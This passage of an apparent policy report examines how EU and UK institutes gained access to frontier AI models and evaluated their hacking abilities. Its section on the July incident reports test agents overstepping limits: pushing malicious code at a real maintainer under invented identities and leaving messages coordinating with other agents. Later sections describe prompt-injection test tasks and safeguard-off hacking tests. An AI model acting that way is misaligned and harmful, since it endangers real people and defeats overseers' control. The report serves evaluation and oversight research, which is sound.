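### From the April announcement to the June offer

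Anthropic announced the first version, Claude Mythos Preview, in April and kept it off general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave access to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that began with more than 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. According to Techzine, members may use the model only for defensive purposes, such as finding and fixing flaws in their own software. Most of the first members were American, and Semafor reported that none were based in the EU. Britain's AI Security Institute could also test the model before the EU could, as heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* notes.

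Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments rely on, but no European institution could see the findings, according to The Next Web. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access. By 4 May Anthropic had briefed the Commission on the model's hacking abilities. The two had also discussed whether European companies, particularly banks, could use it to test their defences, Agence Europe reported.

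The pressure grew in May. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, calling for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed, IAPP reported.

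At the end of May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing as the first EU agency with access.

Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos but set no date. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the EU and Anthropic still had to agree on how ENISA would use the model securely. According to heise online, they were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while European bodies used Mythos. The EU has reason to worry about that access. If ENISA used Mythos to look for flaws in the Commission's email servers, a list of those flaws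 could end up on an American company's computers.

### The American export order

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to selected partners. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that officials had learned of a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic considered the order too broad, but it switched both models off worldwide because it could not check the nationality of users on shared cloud servers.

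The Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*) and opened talks with the White House. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". American organisations regained access first, as Euronews reported on 27 June in *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026). The United States had lifted the restrictions for other countries by 7 July, according to Bertuzzi's *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026).

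Press reports differ on whether ENISA already had access when the order came. The Next Web lists it among the organisations the order cut off, and Bertuzzi also writes that it had gained restricted access. The Commission, whose own statement is better evidence, said on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

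The American order explains only part of the delay. About 102 days passed between Anthropic's offer and the Commission's announcement on 10 September that ENISA had the model, and the restrictions were in force for at most 25 of them. They may also have made Anthropic more cautious afterwards.

### What ENISA received in September

Regnier said on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was "now testing it", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months, counting from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners. The delay was five months if counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April.

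When ENISA received Mythos 5, Anthropic already had a newer version, Mythos 5.1. That version remained closed to the agency for the time being, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The EU had originally asked for Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5.

Neither side has published the terms, so it is not publicly known how long the access lasts, whether ENISA may publish its findings, or whether it may share results with the AI Office and national institutes. Project Glasswing's rules presumably apply, because ENISA is testing how well the model detects vulnerabilities, which fits the programme's defensive purpose. No test results had become public by early December.

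OpenAI was much quicker to give ENISA access. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber model. ENISA then received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The earlier arrangement may have helped, since ENISA and OpenAI would not have had to negotiate everything again.

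No French or German public body is publicly known to have had its own access to Mythos. The Next Web wrote in June that the American order had cut off European governments, but it did not name any, and the Commission's statement contradicts the article's claim about ENISA. Some European companies may have had access through Project Glasswing, which had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to IAPP. Its members found over 10,000 vulnerabilities in the first month. INESIA, BSI and DE-AISI would have to rely on whatever ENISA may pass on.

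### Whether these were the first AI Act checks

Some reports describe ENISA's tests as an application of the AI Act. Levy (2026), in *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act*, calls them the first checks under the Act but quotes no statement from the Commission or ENISA to support this. The Next Web calls the case one of the first clear examples of the system that the Act was meant to create. It bases this on a reading of Article 55 as letting regulators examine models, but that article sets out providers' duties. The Commission's power to evaluate a model comes from Article 92.

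Regnier, speaking for the Commission, instead attributed the September access to "constructive engagement with Anthropic", and the reports of the announcement mention no formal request under the Act. ENISA could have carried out a formal evaluation only if the Commission had appointed it as an expert, and no such appointment is publicly known. A month later, Euronews described the incidents at AI laboratories, rather than ENISA's tests, as the first test of the Act's enforcement.

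The European Commission had drawn this distinction in July in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It said that testing AI for cyber defence is meant to find out whether a model is suitable for a particular security task, while an evaluation under the AI Act assesses the model's risks and whether the provider has reduced them enough. It added that the two need different skills and resources. A model that finds 50 flaws in a hospital's software might do very well in the first kind of test, but the same result would count as a warning in the second.

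ENISA's access was therefore a voluntary cybersecurity arrangement. The AI Act may have helped bring it about, because Anthropic knew from May that the Commission was prepared to use its new powers, and access came 39 days after those powers took effect. But the Commission has not said whether pressure influenced Anthropic's decision. ENISA's results cannot replace the Commission's own evaluation.

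### What an evaluator can learn at each level of access

"Access" can mean anything from a customer account to a copy of the model. An evaluator with a customer account uses the same public interface as any other user, including criminals. This is a good way to test safeguards but a poor way to measure what the model could do without them.

Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but its safeguards block 90% of all attempts. The evaluator will see about six successes, the same number that a much weaker model with no safeguards might achieve. If someone then publishes a way around the safeguards, the first model will be able to complete about 60 tasks, while the weaker one will still complete only six. Open refusals hint to the evaluator that the model may be more capable than its score shows, but a model may also answer a dangerous request with a deliberately weak attempt.

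A version with reduced safeguards solves this problem because the evaluator can measure the 60 directly. The evaluator can also compare it with the public version to work out how much protection depends on the safeguards. The developer takes a larger risk, since anyone who steals the evaluator's login gets a model that helps with attacks.

Testing before release mainly gains time. The evaluator may run the same tests before release as after it, but before release the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or delay the launch, and a government can warn hospitals before attackers have the model. But the developer may keep training the model after the test, so the released version can behave differently.

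Internal documents and weights reveal the most. Documents can show what the developer found in its own tests, which incidents it had and which risks it accepted. With the weights, which are the model's learned numbers, an evaluator can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, study its internal activity and run tests that the developer cannot watch. A local copy would also keep working if the developer switched off its servers, though an American export order could still make it illegal to use. Weights are the most valuable thing to steal, so few developers of closed models would hand them over.

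| Level of access | ENISA and Mythos 5 | ENISA and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | None; Anthropic admits only approved users | Model released on 3 September |
| Reduced safeguards | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Before release | About three months after the first partners; no general release | No known access before release |
| Internal documents or weights | No publicly known access | No publicly known access |

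The second row matters most for judging ENISA's results. The Next Web points out that Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards from Mythos 5 and that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA is using. If ENISA reported that Mythos 5 had failed to break into a replica of a power station, readers would need to know whether the model lacked the ability or was blocked by its safeguards.

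### The Commission's July plan

The Commission presented its action plan on 7 July, while ENISA was still waiting for access to Mythos. The plan contains nine measures but has no legal force, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. Unnamed critics in Bertuzzi's report saw it as a typical EU reflex to produce paperwork. Three of the measures concern access and testing.

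By the end of 2026, the Commission and ENISA are to write a "Blueprint" on how providers can give European organisations access to models with advanced hacking abilities. It will cover who should qualify, how they must protect the model, and what the EU should do if a provider or a foreign government withdraws access. The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states. The Blueprint would have given ENISA and Anthropic a template for their negotiations, but it adds no duties for providers, so they could still refuse access.

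ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are also to set up a secure platform for testing AI in cyber defence by the end of the year. Participants will bring their own tools, pay their own costs and use their own access keys to the models. The platform could save BSI or ANSSI from building another replica of a power grid, but it will not help them get access to Mythos.

The measure closest to the work of INESIA and DE-AISI is a European centre for evaluating AI models, planned for 2027. Most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and the Commission wants providers to have a European option. The centre will examine systemic risks, including cyberattacks, and is to build on the evaluation skills emerging in member states. France and Germany could lend it staff and test methods, or they could end up competing with it for the same few specialists.

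The plan also suggests how outside findings could reach the AI Office through the provider. The code of practice requires providers to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own, and to send any available external reports to the Office. If a provider that follows the code chose INESIA to test its model, the provider would send the Office INESIA's report, and INESIA would not have to break a promise of confidentiality. Whether a state institute would qualify may depend on the evaluator criteria the Commission intends to propose.

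### Dependence on American models

The export order showed Europeans that Washington could take away a model that an American company was willing to share. Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the order confirmed some of Europe's worst fears. The Commission also warned in its plan that Europe would otherwise remain a "vulnerable user" of systems that others can suddenly switch off.

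Better contracts would not remove this dependence. The Record notes that no laboratory developing the most advanced models is headquartered in the EU, and that European companies' share of the European cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017 to about 15%. The Finnish MEP Aura Salla argued in the Parliament that cloud infrastructure is a bigger problem than the models themselves. A French model running on American servers could still be affected by an order from the US government.

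The Commission estimates that Europe needs hundreds of billions of euros in mostly private investment to develop its own advanced models. The Record lists only €200 million for AI in cybersecurity and €100 million for defence technology start-ups. The total, about $342 million, is what Meta is expected to spend on capital investment in a single day of 2026. So for the next few years, INESIA and DE-AISI will mostly be testing American models, with the permission of American companies and, at times, the American government.

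### Whether France and Germany would get access sooner together

One argument for cooperation is that a developer would find a joint request for a model from France and Germany harder to refuse than separate ones from INESIA and DE-AISI. The two countries have about a third of the EU's population, and few AI companies would want to offend both governments at once. The Czech MEP Markéta Gregorová made a similar case for the whole EU, urging it to use its market and regulatory power to obtain Mythos, according to Agence Europe. Anthropic's offer in May gives this some support, since it followed weeks of demands from ministers, central bankers and parliamentarians.

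But something else clearly mattered more to Anthropic than market size. The Commission was negotiating for a market of about 450 million people, including France and Germany, and still took more than three months after the offer to get access. Britain, with less than a sixth of that population, could test Mythos much earlier.

One explanation is that developers prefer evaluators that cannot punish them. Bertuzzi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have favoured evaluations with the British institute because it has no regulatory power. Such a preference would help INESIA, and perhaps DE-AISI despite its ties to two regulators. However, OpenAI gave ENISA its models quickly even though the Commission, which would soon supervise OpenAI, was involved, so the choice seems to depend partly on the company.

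Security was probably a larger obstacle with Mythos. Anthropic repeatedly justified its restrictions by the danger of misuse, and the talks after its offer were largely about secure access. Adding a second government to an access agreement would not make logins harder to steal, and if the model ran in both Paris and Berlin, Anthropic would have to worry about security at two sites.

A joint request from France and Germany would not have helped against the American order in June. Washington refused to exempt even Britain, a close intelligence partner whose institute was already familiar with the model. France and Germany might have more influence on the White House together than apart, but no developer could have given them access while the order applied.

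France and Germany cannot create a legal duty to provide access by acting together, because the power to demand it lies with the Commission. If that power helped persuade Anthropic in September, the two governments would gain more by supporting the Commission's use of it than by sending their own joint letter.

INESIA and DE-AISI could still make it easier for a developer to agree by offering one secure test site, one confidentiality agreement and a joint team. A company would then have to negotiate only once and protect its model in only one place. OpenAI's quick release of Astra to ENISA suggests that an existing arrangement can shorten the wait for the next model, although ENISA's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 shows that this does not always happen. The two institutes would first need the common rules on confidential results that their governments left out in July.

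## The UK AI Security Institute and its agreement with Germany

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) already has the dedicated budget and agreements with developers that INESIA and DE-AISI lack. It has no more power over companies than they do, so its record is a good guide to what an institute can achieve with skill and voluntary access.

### Budget, staff and access

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set aside £66 million for AISI in the financial year 2025–26 and £60 million a year after that in its research plans to 2030. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million but did not say over what period it would be spent (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If AISI spent the new money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise to £100 million. Bitkom wants €75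 million a year for DE-AISI, which would be well below that.

By July 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested over 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT (2026). It also publishes Inspect, a free software platform for running evaluations, which DE-AISI can use without any agreement between governments.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and with attracting top technical people despite paying less than private companies. This is mildly encouraging for Germany, where public pay rules may hinder recruitment at DE-AISI. But AISI can offer recruits the chance to test models that hardly anyone outside the developers has seen, which DE-AISI cannot yet do.

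### The test on Zero Energy

AISI took five months to design, build and secure its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research and has reasonably good defences. It signs or encrypts internal traffic, gives administrators a dedicated workstation and runs attack-detection software on its machines.

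In the task described by Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login for the network's Windows systems. It had to obtain the hash, or scrambled form, of the main administrator's password for the research part of the network. An attacker who has this hash can often log in as the administrator without learning the password. The evaluators gave the models no guidance beyond this goal.

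| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the defences, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

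Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, so GPT-6.2 Astra may sometimes fail. The evidence is still much stronger than Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts on an easier network in April. For GPT-6 Astra, counting only completed runs could overstate the success rate if the unfinished runs were the difficult ones.

Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost come to about $2,000, which even an institute without a budget line could afford. The specialists' five months of work on the network cost far more. AISI also needed enough computing capacity to test several copies of the model at once, because it had a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November and twelve runs of median length would have taken about 185 hours one after another.

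### What limits the result

Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, and nobody was responding to alarms. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it did not work well inside the simulation. This may have mattered because the goal of the test was to steal a login secret. The machines also lacked the security updates issued since September.

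AISI mistakenly misconfigured a router, which helped the models further. They could fake connections from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers. The test is therefore better evidence of what the models do once they can reach a network's internal systems than of how well they get in from outside.

Other differences could make real companies either harder or easier to attack than Zero Energy. Zero Energy was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, on which most organisations now rely, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on cloud systems. But attackers often get into real companies through employees who click on false links or old machines that nobody updates. AISI also points out that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

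None of these limits explains why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time under the same conditions while its successors succeeded. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how a particular company would fare.

The NCSC used the finding to urge organisations to reassess their risks. In Germany, the BSI could both help design such a network and warn companies about the results.

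AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote after the test, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If every new model passes, AISI can no longer use the range to tell which is more dangerous and needs a harder range. AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it expected to test other developers' models too, which will at least show whether those models have caught up with OpenAI's.

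Replacing tests so quickly is expensive, which gives institutes a good reason to share the work. France could build a simulated hospital while Germany built a simulated bank, and each could use both. They would have to keep the designs secret, because a model trained on a leaked solution could pass by reproducing it.

### The July incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents it was testing had taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* traces these actions to a single hacking exercise, which the institute had run 122 times with seven models. Agents went beyond the exercise in ten runs, and AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

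In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that several attempts had nearly succeeded before vigilant people stopped them.

The agents reached the internet without breaking out of their test environment, because AISI had deliberately given them access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, three days before a general security alarm picked up unusual traffic. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

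AISI had also made mistakes in the instructions for some runs, which led agents to believe that they could not solve the exercise by permitted means. This only partly explains their behaviour, because agents also went too far in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave real people alone, and AISI had not thought such an instruction clearly necessary for models with alignment training (training to act as their developers intend).

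Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 contained unauthorised actions. That rate does not reliably indicate how often the model would behave this way elsewhere, partly because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise and giving instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

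The institute is adding finer internet access controls to its simulated networks, and evaluators must justify that access each time. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and extra checks that a task has a permitted solution. It is searching past tests for similar behaviour and planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### What a new institute needs before such tests

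Wählisch concludes from the incident that DE-AISI should tightly restrict agents' contact with the outside world, watch them throughout a test and set firm limits on their behaviour. He also wants independent reviewers to examine any serious incident, and the institute to examine its own security as strictly as it examines AI companies' security.

Continuous monitoring has to be mostly automatic. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens. Much of that was probably the model rereading earlier text, but even if only a tenth was new, one person would need about nine working weeks to read the new text at normal speed. AISI used software to scan the records of its July runs and had experts analyse them by hand. Before its first long test, a new institute needs both scanning software and expert analysts, plus a program that cuts the connection when an agent contacts an address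 outside the permitted list.

Most agents need the internet only to download tools. Evaluators can copy common software packages to a local server and let the agent use those. This makes the test slightly less realistic, because a human attacker could look up anything, but a mistake in the instructions is much less likely to affect anyone outside the test.

Someone must also have the authority to stop a test at any hour. AISI could stop a test quickly because it ran both the test and the computers. At INESIA or DE-AISI, the evaluators might work for one public body and use another's computers, and a third might have signed the agreement with the developer. The institutes would have to decide in advance who may shut down the test and the computers, and who tells the people affected.

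France and Germany could easily start their exchange with containment methods, because neither institute has to reveal anything about an unreleased model to explain how it contains one. If the two later run a joint test, they will need common containment rules anyway, because an agent that escapes through the German connection would cause problems for both.

### Finding a danger without being able to act

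AISI can show that a model is dangerous, but it cannot make the developer strengthen the safeguards, delay the release or submit to another test. This lack of power is also why Wählisch worries that such an institute may soften its criticism. The institute needs access to closed models to do useful work, and an offended company can withhold its next one.

AISI's conduct in 2026 only weakly supports the worry about softened criticism. After the July incident, it named both developers and published how many actions each model had taken. OpenAI still gave it GPT-6.2 Astra before release in November. But the incident report mostly criticised AISI's own methods, and the December result agreed with OpenAI's published assessment. An institute risks much more by reporting that a company's safeguards are too weak for the model to go on sale. Outsiders would also struggle to notice softened criticism,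 because they see only the final text.

Some British observers also doubt that goodwill is enough. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's reliance on early access has come under threat, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to obtain models among the gaps in Britain's rules. It lists the lack of power to stop a dangerous model as a separate gap, so even a right to test every model would not let AISI hold one back.

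The best argument for voluntary cooperation is that companies give evaluators more access, and give it earlier. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra days before its launch, with the safeguards off. It was running Mythos 5 without its filters by 25 July, almost seven weeks before the Commission announced that ENISA had the model. A developer can show a friendly evaluator an unfinished model without worrying that an awkward result will start a legal case. It also benefits if the evaluator finds a weakness before criminals do. By contrast, the AI Office must follow the AI Act's procedures, and lawyers disagree about whether its powers cover testing before release.

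This reply is convincing about the timing of access but less so about its depth. The Commission can demand source code, which a company might never volunteer, but by early December it had not publicly used its power to evaluate a model. So nobody yet knows how late or limited compelled access would be. The comparison with ENISA is also imperfect because ENISA's access was voluntary too, so the comparison shows that Anthropic trusted one public body sooner than another.

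Early access also helps less if the institute has only a few days. OpenAI could have adjusted its filters between AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra and the launch, but it could hardly have retrained the model.

Britain has voluntary access, which helps most before a release, but lacks the legal powers that help when a developer ignores what the evaluator finds. Germany could have both if DE-AISI and developers agreed beforehand on which findings would go to the AI Office. Without such an agreement, Germany would be in much the same position as Britain, despite the AI Act.

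### The German-British statement

In mid-2026, Germany also agreed to cooperate with AISI. The joint statement, published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, is part of a science and technology partnership under the friendship treaty the UK and Germany signed in 2025. It brings together AISI, DE-AISI, DSIT and Germany's digital and interior ministries.

The wording is close to that of the Franco-German Council conclusions. In both texts, the governments promise to "build capability through exchanges of knowledge and expertise". Germany is the only country that signed both, so its officials probably reused a phrase they liked. The differences are more informative:

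| Subject | German-British statement | AI safety paragraph in the Franco-German conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Share it on AI evaluation | Share it, without naming evaluation |
| Exchanges of expertise | Through collaboration between teams | No method given |
| Research priorities | Align them | Not mentioned |
| Cybersecurity | Named as part of the work on evaluation | Not mentioned |
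| AI Office | Minister Wildberger refers to its competences | Not named; a promise to contribute to "European efforts" |

Aligning research priorities is the most useful addition because DE-AISI can work on something else if AISI is already studying how to monitor agents during a test. The mention of cybersecurity is less surprising, since the debate about Mythos had made it Germany's most urgent concern.

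Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* says the agreement also strengthens work on international standards, but the statement contains no commitment on standards. It also includes no budget, deadline, planned joint test or rule on confidential results. On these points, the statement offers Germany no more than its cooperation with France does.

Wildberger added that the cooperation reflects Germany's EU membership and the AI Office's powers under the AI Act, and that it did not rule out working with other partners. The AI Office appears in Germany's agreement with Britain, which is outside the EU, but not in the paragraph agreed with France. Germany probably had more need to reassure Brussels about Britain, because a close partnership with AISI could look like a way around the EU's own supervisor. France and Germany are both bound by the AI Act and had less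 reason to mention the office.

The reference appears only in the minister's quoted comment, not in the two governments' joint commitments. It signals that Germany does not want the partnership to interfere with the AI Office's work. It does not oblige AISI to send the AI Office anything, and Germany did not promise to pass on what it learns from Britain.

### What Germany gains from each partner

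Britain can help DE-AISI become competent faster. British evaluators have tested dozens of models, built networks like Zero Energy and dealt with a serious accident of their own. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Britain has often helped other countries set up similar institutes. A German engineer who spent six months at AISI could learn how to prepare a test in the few days before a release, which INESIA is not publicly known to have done.

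The joint statement does not automatically give Germany access to the models. A company that lets AISI test an unreleased model has not agreed to share it with Germany. AISI could introduce DE-AISI to developers and vouch for its security, but each developer would still decide whether to grant access. Britain itself can lose access, as the American export order showed in June.

DE-AISI will also have to share AISI's time with other partners. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* describes bilateral partnerships with several countries and work with research bodies in the world's major economies. AISI's roughly 100 technical staff cannot train evaluators for all of them and keep building harder tests.

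France can teach Germany less than Britain can about testing models before release, but it brings specialists in industrial systems and measurement. It also shares Germany's legal position, since both countries have national authorities that work with the AI Office and seats on the AI Board, where they can raise a finding about a model together. Britain has no seat on the Board and no market surveillance authority under the AI Act.

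A British finding can still reach the AI Office if the provider follows the code of practice and has an AISI report to pass on. DE-AISI could also repeat a published British test on a model already on sale and give the AI Office its own result without breaking any commitment.

If AISI published a method for getting a model to attack hospital equipment, Germany's agreement with Britain would help DE-AISI learn from the British team how to run the test safely. Germany's agreement with France would help it repeat the test with INESIA on equipment used in both countries. DE-AISI could then ask the French and German governments to put the result before the AI Board, but neither agreement obliges anyone to do so.

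## Joint tests and declarations by larger groups of governments

Before its agreement with Germany, France had already tested AI models with other governments through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which dates from November 2024. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the network's guidance for evaluators, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor, represents the EU and so sits in the same network as INESIA. Germany was not on the list in July 2026 and is not publicly known to have joined since. It takes part only indirectly, as an EU member state.

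The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The American institute, which hosted the meeting, has since promised to keep advocating for US interests in the network (CAISI, 2026). Members that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to count a model's failures, and most of the network's work concerns such measurement questions.

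### Fraud and data leaks in nine languages

The first joint exercise, in 2024, used models that are now obsolete. The second, whose report Japan AISI lists under the title *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, covered ordinary conversations. The third, which the members presented in Vancouver in July 2025, tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The members wanted to learn how to test agents, not to rank products, and they did not name the models, so nobody could use the results against a provider.

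Singapore's institute led one half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools for actions such as reading a file or sending money. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but led the agent to a document with a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. A third group consisted of careless requests, such as one to post a file of tweets that included a password. An agent passed if it refused the crime, ignored the hidden instruction or left out the password.

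Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages on two models, once per task. The larger, closed-weight model behaved safely in 46% of cases on average, and the smaller, open-weight model in 23%. The best results in the earlier exercise on conversations were around 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

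The other institutes translated the tasks and had people judge the results in their languages. France's evaluators found that the larger model was less safe in French than in English (51% against 60%), while the smaller one was safer in French (35% against 24%). They found no pattern in the refusals. On similar requests for deceptive emails, a model might refuse in English and comply in French, or the reverse, depending on the wording.

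Canada's evaluators, who worked on Farsi, report an English pass rate of 57.1% for the larger model, while the French evaluators report 60%. Seah and colleagues do not explain the gap. One team may have left out tasks that nobody could judge, which would be enough to move the figure by three points. With 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

The Canadians also warn against taking a high safety score as reassurance. In Farsi, both models resisted hidden instructions better than in English, apparently because they were worse at carrying them out. The tools failed more often, and an agent that began a harmful task often completed only part of it. The Canadians expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

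### Who decides whether an agent passed

Two other language models also graded every attempt. Their grades differed from the human evaluators' grades in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. Some agents began carrying out a malicious request and then stopped to ask a question. The human evaluators counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some grading models counted it as a pass.

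Human evaluators also disagreed with each other. An evaluator who thinks an agent can safely send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name will pass an agent that another evaluator fails for the same behavior. Seah and colleagues recommend deciding how to judge such cases before the test.

France tried to improve the grading by revising the grading model's instructions. Under the original instructions, the grading model had to identify the type of task before judging the result. The evaluators already knew the type, so France dropped that question. It added one about whether the agent's tools had failed, which helps distinguish an agent that was unwilling to do harm from one that was unable to. France tested the new instructions on a model it ran itself, as a proof of concept.

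### Two hacking benchmarks and three teams

Britain, Australia and the AI Office ran the other half of the exercise, on hacking. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the Office carried out tests itself. Seah and colleagues do not list a French institute among those that ran or analysed these tests, although hacking is now one of INESIA's main subjects.

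The three teams gave two open models, E and F, puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. The puzzles came from two collections, Intercode, which has 79, and the much harder Cybench, which has 40. The standard set-up allowed ten attempts per puzzle, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a command line and Python. Each team then varied different settings to see how much the scores changed.

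- **Prompts:** With the standard instructions, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode attempts. Two sets of extra reasoning instructions lowered this to about 62%. A statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect of prompts.
- **Tools:** When the evaluators took away the Python tool, the agents mostly ran Python from the command line instead. Scores fell slightly, but on Intercode Model E used 13 times as many tokens and Model F 120 times as many.
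- **Token limits:** Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens brought almost no additional successes.
- **Randomness:** A setting called temperature controls how varied a model's output is. Model E did clearly worse at high temperatures, while Model F hardly changed. (The list of key findings has the two models the wrong way round.)

The result on token limits is out of date, because McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models make good use of far larger budgets. If the network had made 2.5 million tokens a permanent standard in 2025, evaluators following it a year later would have badly underestimated the best models. A common protocol needs a rule for choosing the limit, such as raising it until the score stops rising, more than a fixed number.

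Faults in the tests also lowered the models' scores. In one puzzle, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agents could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser, and both models failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of Model E's. More capable models would probably have worked around many of these faults. But if one institute repaired the faults and another did not, their scores for the same model would differ.

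Seah and colleagues report the hacking results by model and setting, and do not compare the three teams' scores under the standard set-up. Their work is therefore good evidence of which settings matter, but not of how closely two governments would agree if they ran the same test independently, which is the comparison INESIA and DE-AISI would most need.

### Eight successes against five

Chance alone can produce a large disagreement. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in some attempts but not in others, so an evaluator who tried each of those 45 once would have recorded success or failure more or less by luck.

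Suppose INESIA and DE-AISI each let the same model attack a simulated hospital network ten times. It succeeds eight times in Paris and five times in Berlin. A minister who reads "80%" and "50%" will probably think one of the institutes made a mistake.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For eight successes in ten, the lower end is the rate at which a model would succeed eight or more times only 2.5% of the time:

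P(8 or more successes in 10, if the true rate is 44.4%) ≈ 0.025

The upper end works the same way in the other direction. This gives:

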